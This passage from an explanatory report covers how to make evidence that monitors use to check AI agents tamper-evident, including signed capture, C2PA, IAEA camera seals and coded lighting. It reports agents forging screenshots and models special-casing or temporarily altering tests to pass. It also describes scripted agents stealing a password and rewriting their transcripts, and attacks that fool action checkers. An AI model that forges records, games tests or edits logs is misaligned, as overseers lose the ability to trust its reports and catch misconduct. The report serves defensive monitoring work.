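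A signature alone doesn't prevent replay either, because yesterday's recording still has a valid one. The signed data has to include a trustworthy timestamp or a run number. Ordinary processing, such as shrinking a screenshot before passing it to a model, changes the hash, so the signature no longer matches. The system has to check the signature before this processing or keep a signed record of each edit.

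### Content Credentials and the Nikon flaw

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for provenance, meaning a checkable record of where a piece of data came from and what happened to it afterwards. Under the technical specification, *Content Credentials* (C2PA, 2025), a camera or editing program records statements about a file, called assertions, and signs a claim that covers them. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest, and a file can carry several manifests. The standard uses existing technology where possible, including X.509 certificates, which websites use to prove their identity.

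Trust in a manifest depends on who signed it, because a verifier can confirm the signer's identity but has to rely on the signer for the accuracy of the claims. In 2025 a trusted camera signed false claims.

That August, Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera through a new service aimed at media organisations and others who need highly trustworthy images. About a week later, the photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera could merge an existing picture from an uncertified camera into a new exposure and sign the result. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reports that the composite passed a public verification tool. Horshack later got the camera to sign an entirely AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane.

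The cryptography worked correctly, but the camera's software didn't check where all the pixels had come from before signing them. As a result, a genuine signature implied a false origin.

Nikon suspended the service, at first without giving a cause, according to RedShark News' *Nikon suspends C2PA on Z6 III*. In a later email, quoted in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), Nikon said it had confirmed the problem on 4 September and would invalidate all the certificates it had issued since the launch. Photographers could no longer use the credentials on their pictures as proof of provenance, even if the pictures were genuine. Despite the suspension, cameras that already held a certificate could keep signing new pictures until their owners next connected them to Nikon's online service.

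Revoking the certificates had less effect than it should have, because the available verification tools did not check for revocation by default. When Horshack forced them to check, the false pictures failed verification. Other verification sites still accepted the pictures, according to heise online's *Photo news*. Nikon's service was still disabled in August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

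The owner of the tray camera could avoid some of these problems because they control both the camera and the verifier. They could register the camera's public key directly, revoke it if someone compromised the camera, and choose a camera that can't merge or import pictures.

### Signing at the sensor

The later a camera signs an image, the more chances an attacker has to tamper with it first. Apple (2026) argues that when a device signs only the finished picture, an attacker can feed false pixels into the connection from the sensor, or take over the operating system and alter the picture before it is signed. In a new camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro, the sensor itself signs the pixel data immediately after capture. Apple's servers then turn the data into a viewable picture and sign the result. Apple can later revoke a single photo or every photo from one sensor, according to its announcement,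 quoted in *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026). This should harm honest users less than Nikon's mass revocation.

Apple also replaces the phone's own clock with two cryptographic timestamps, one obtained before the capture and one after. The phone fetches a new timestamp every 15 minutes on average. That is accurate enough to show that a photograph was taken yesterday, but may be too coarse to match a photograph to the right attempt when a robot makes one every minute. If a picture's timestamps are 10:00 and 10:12, a reviewer can't tell from them whether the phone took it before or after a run that began at 10:10.

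Developers objected that someone could photograph a screen with such a phone, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* addresses this by checking that the subject is three-dimensional. That should expose a screen held in front of the tray camera, but a cube hovering above the tray would pass because it is a real three-dimensional object. Sony's service also covered only still pictures as of December 2026, so it couldn't authenticate a video of the whole run.

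### Cameras in nuclear facilities

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses cameras to help verify that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The people it monitors run the building, can reach the cameras while inspectors are away, and may have a strong motive to hide something. Tampering was already a design concern when the cameras used Super-8 film. A 1970s article in the IAEA Bulletin listed "tamper-proof/tamper-indicating" among the requirements for surveillance equipment.

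A tamper-indicating camera must be very difficult to get into without leaving a trace, but it doesn't have to keep a determined intruder out. According to the IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards*, the housings of the agency's cameras indicate tampering and record details of the event. The IAEA describes a newer surveillance system in which a secure core protects both the critical electronics and the optical sensor, and three layers of cryptography protect the data. The cryptography can't replace the tamper-indicating seal, because someone who swapped the sensor could have the camera sign false data. It is still needed, because someone could alter the recordings without touching the camera.

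The record must also be continuous. *Containment and Surveillance* (2021) says that a device must work for as long as an inspector is away, for example three months, and that falsified data must be recognisable. The IAEA's newer cameras have long-lasting batteries, so cutting the electricity doesn't immediately stop them. If a camera also numbers each picture and signs the number, nobody can remove a picture without leaving a gap in the numbering. The monitor has to treat that gap, like an empty transcript, as a reason to investigate.

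Inspectors compare the recordings with other evidence. A report from PNNL, a US national laboratory, considers cameras at the stations where workers connect and remove cylinders in a uranium enrichment plant. The recordings could give inspectors an independent count to compare with the operator's declarations. If the operator declares 40 cylinders and the cameras recorded 41, the operator has to explain the difference. The report recommends at least two cameras in case one fails, shifts or has its view blocked.

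A sealed camera housing doesn't prevent someone from staging a scene in front of the lens, so physical inspection is still necessary. The IAEA also uses a laser scanner to compare the layout of rooms with earlier scans and building plans. A robotics laboratory could copy much of this cheaply with a seal on the camera mount, numbered and signed files, and unannounced checks of the tray.

### Records that an agent can't edit

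An agent that takes its own screenshots can forge them, as some did in *WeaveBench*. If the agent works inside a virtual machine, the host computer can capture the screen from outside, where the agent has no access to the capture program, the signing key or the stored files. A monitor can also check what happened against records in other systems, such as a shop's own record of an order, much as Sun and colleagues' verifier consulted files and databases.

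*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested this principle on coding agents, using logs instead of pictures. Each agent worked in an isolated container with no network connection. A program on the host signed a record of every command, file change and result. After the container stopped, the host copied the files and ran tests the agent had never seen.

In the main experiments, the visible tests contradicted the task's specification, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 such tasks, Opus 5.5 5 of 180, and Haiku 5.5 2 of 120. They did this by adding special cases to their code, not by falsifying the record. Adding "This session is recorded" to Sonnet's instructions reduced the number of tasks it cheated on from 22 to 6 of the same 60. An instruction not to special-case the tests, with no mention of observation, reduced it to 1, so the risk of detection may not explain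 the effect.

A separate pilot study gave Sonnet the opportunity to edit the transcript that a reviewer might read. Sonnet edited it in none of 40 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 8.8%. Ghosh told Sonnet in half the runs that a reviewer would read the transcript, but none of Sonnet's commands in any run referred to the folder containing it. Ghosh writes that Sonnet "did not look, rather than looked and refrained". The pilot therefore provides little evidence of what an agent would do if it noticed the opportunity and had a reason to use it.

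Ghosh used scripted agents, with no AI model, to show what such tampering could achieve. One script read a forbidden password file and sent its contents out without reporting it. Another did the same and then rewrote its own transcript. Simple keyword programs stood in for AI judges.

| Evidence examined | Password sent out | Password sent out, transcript rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's report, test logs and file changes | Missed | Missed |
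| Transcript stored where the agent could edit it | Caught | Missed |
| Copy stored outside the agent's reach | Caught | Caught |
| Signed record | Caught | Caught |

The whole improvement in detection here came from moving the transcript out of the agent's reach. The signature also made later changes evident, since verification failed when Ghosh deleted the incriminating entries from the signed record. Tampering should be a problem for a monitor that reads screenshots too, if the agent can edit the copies the monitor receives.

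The complete record also showed that in three other runs, Sonnet altered a test so that it would pass, ran it and then restored the original. The final files contained nothing unusual, and a screenshot of the finished work would presumably not have shown the change either.

Signed records did not remove the need for judgment. In one comparison, an AI judge caught all 55 cheats, while fixed rules applied to the host's records caught 27. In the 40-run pilot, however, only the operating system's network counter revealed an attempted connection. Ghosh, who also wrote the signing software, concludes that judges should read the protected record. The study assumes that the signing keys stayed on the host, which an outsider can't confirm from the published records.

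### Evidence attached to claims

An agent may misread an authentic screenshot and act on the mistake. In *Hallucination as Exploit*, Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026) propose "evidence-carrying" agents, in which an AI model can suggest an action but can't supply the evidence that permits it. Each kind of action has a list of conditions. Before a click, for example, the named button must exist at the position to be clicked, fit the task and come from a trustworthy source. Separate programs check these conditions against the page's code, the text visible in the picture and the accessibility data that screen readers use. They issue a certificate for each condition they confirm. Fixed rules then determine whether the action is allowed, referred to the user or blocked.

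The risk that an unsupported statement from the model gets an action approved is at most

δ_schema + δ_impl + Σ ε_p

Here δ_schema is the probability that the list omits a necessary condition, δ_impl is the probability that a software fault lets the action bypass the rules, and ε_p is the probability that the checkers wrongly certify a false condition p. The sum covers all the false conditions. Suppose an email's recipient is not trusted, the checkers wrongly certify 1% of such recipients, δ_schema is 0.5%, and δ_impl is 0.1%. The risk is then at most 1.6%.

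In 200 complete tasks, the system allowed none of 140 unsafe actions and completed all 60 harmless tasks. In a separate test with 120 browser tasks, it again allowed no unsafe actions but completed only 85.7% of the harmless ones. When the system consulted only one checker instead of requiring the checkers to agree, 40% of the attacks that relied on a false belief got through.

These zeros depend on the checkers being right. Of 1,500 attacks on the original checkers, 15% got an unsafe action approved. After the researchers made four fixes, none of 1,700 attacks did, but the fixes addressed weaknesses the researchers already knew about. In another test, attacking two unfixed sources at once made both give false confirmation every time. An attacker who controls all of the page's code, appearance and accessibility data can therefore still defeat the comparison.

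Incomplete lists of conditions may be a bigger practical problem. By a strict count, GPT-5.4 included only 46% of the conditions that experts thought necessary when it wrote the lists for 12 new tools without help. Repairs and an expert's approval raised this to 100%.

When the researchers also had GPT-5.4 judge the actions directly, it allowed 99% of the unsafe ones. With a different setup and a smaller set of tasks, the same model allowed none of 40 ordinary unsafe actions but 7 of 30 designed to mislead it. The 99% figure is so a poor guide to how AI judges perform in general, although the 7 misses support the case for independent evidence.

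The condition "the cube is resting in the tray" could require a certificate from a scale, so that the visual judge could propose a success but not approve one by itself.

### Coded light and unpredictable challenges

Signed capture requires control of the camera, but a monitor may receive video from a visitor's phone or a contractor's equipment. The method in *Noise-Coded Illumination* (Michael, Hao and colleagues, 2025) requires the owner to control the lamps instead. Each lamp's brightness varies in a secret pattern that resembles ordinary camera noise. People notice at most a slight flicker.

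Consider one pixel in a still scene lit by a single lamp. Its brightness at time t is

y(t) = (l + c(t)) × r + n(t)

where l is the lamp's average power, c(t) the secret variation around that average, r the share of the light that reaches the pixel, and n(t) the noise. Someone who knows c(t) can, in principle, multiply the brightness of each frame by the code and average over many frames. The constant light and the noise mostly cancel out, which leaves a value proportional to r. Repeating this for every pixel gives a picture of the scene as that lamp alone would light it. An object that somebody added afterwards doesn't vary with the code, so it appears not to reflect the lamp's light.

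The code also shows when footage was recorded. In one test, the researchers edited an interview to use answers from an earlier sound check. The recovered code showed that the interviewee had given those answers before hearing the questions. With a coded lamp above the tray, a recording from the previous day would contain that day's code instead of the current one. However, a photograph placed in the tray would reflect the lamp's light, so it would not look like an edit.

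Michael and colleagues tested the method against some basic attacks by forgers who knew about it. They argue that even a forger who discovers the code has to create a second consistent picture of the lighting. They present the method as one part of a wider analysis, not as proof of authenticity by itself.

A simpler method is a visible challenge. The owner could put a small light beside the tray and switch it on or off at random in each of 20 short intervals. An earlier recording would match the pattern by chance about once in a million attempts. A forger who can edit the video live could add the flashes, so the check works best when the forger has little time to respond. For video calls, Michael and colleagues cite a 2022 system by Gerstner and Farid that changes the colour of part of the screen and checks for the change in the video.

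A challenge to a signing camera doesn't need to use light. At the start of a run, the verifier sends the camera a new random number, which the camera signs together with the footage. This rules out reusing a signature from an earlier run and removes the ambiguity that timestamps 12 minutes apart would leave.

### Standards for detecting injected video

A company that checks identities remotely can't seal the applicant's phone or control the room. Good liveness detection can easily recognise a screen held up to the lens, which encourages attackers to use injection instead, according to Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*. They often do this with virtual cameras or phone emulators, as ID Tech Wire's *New standard introduced for assessing biometric injection attacks* explains. ISO/IEC 30107-3 had long been the standard test for presentation attacks, such as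 the held-up screen, but there was no standard test for injection.

The European standards body CEN published the specification CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, in November 2024. It is provisional for its first three years and covers faces, voices and other biometric data. A test that follows it must also measure whether the product accepts genuine users.

The scope of SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), the Swedish edition of the European specification, excludes presentation attack tests and the evaluation of cryptographic components. A product could therefore pass and still accept a mask, or have a flaw in its signing software like Nikon's. An international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, is being developed with the European specification as its starting point, according to Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on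 the way*.

### Protection at each stage

| Stage | Measures | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Physical inspection, three-dimensional checks, a separate instrument such as a scale | Someone restores the scene before the inspection, or misleads the instrument too |
| Sensor | Tamper-indicating housing, a second camera | Both cameras have a poor view |
| Transmission and storage | Signatures with run numbers or challenges, coded light, injection detection, capture outside the agent's reach | Stolen keys, or software that signs false data |
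| Interpretation | Certificates from independent checkers | The checkers make the same mistake, or the list omits a condition |

Protecting transmission also makes errors at other stages easier to investigate. If a visual judge wrongly accepts a hovering cube, the owner can have a better judge review the unaltered recording and find out how often the same error has happened before.
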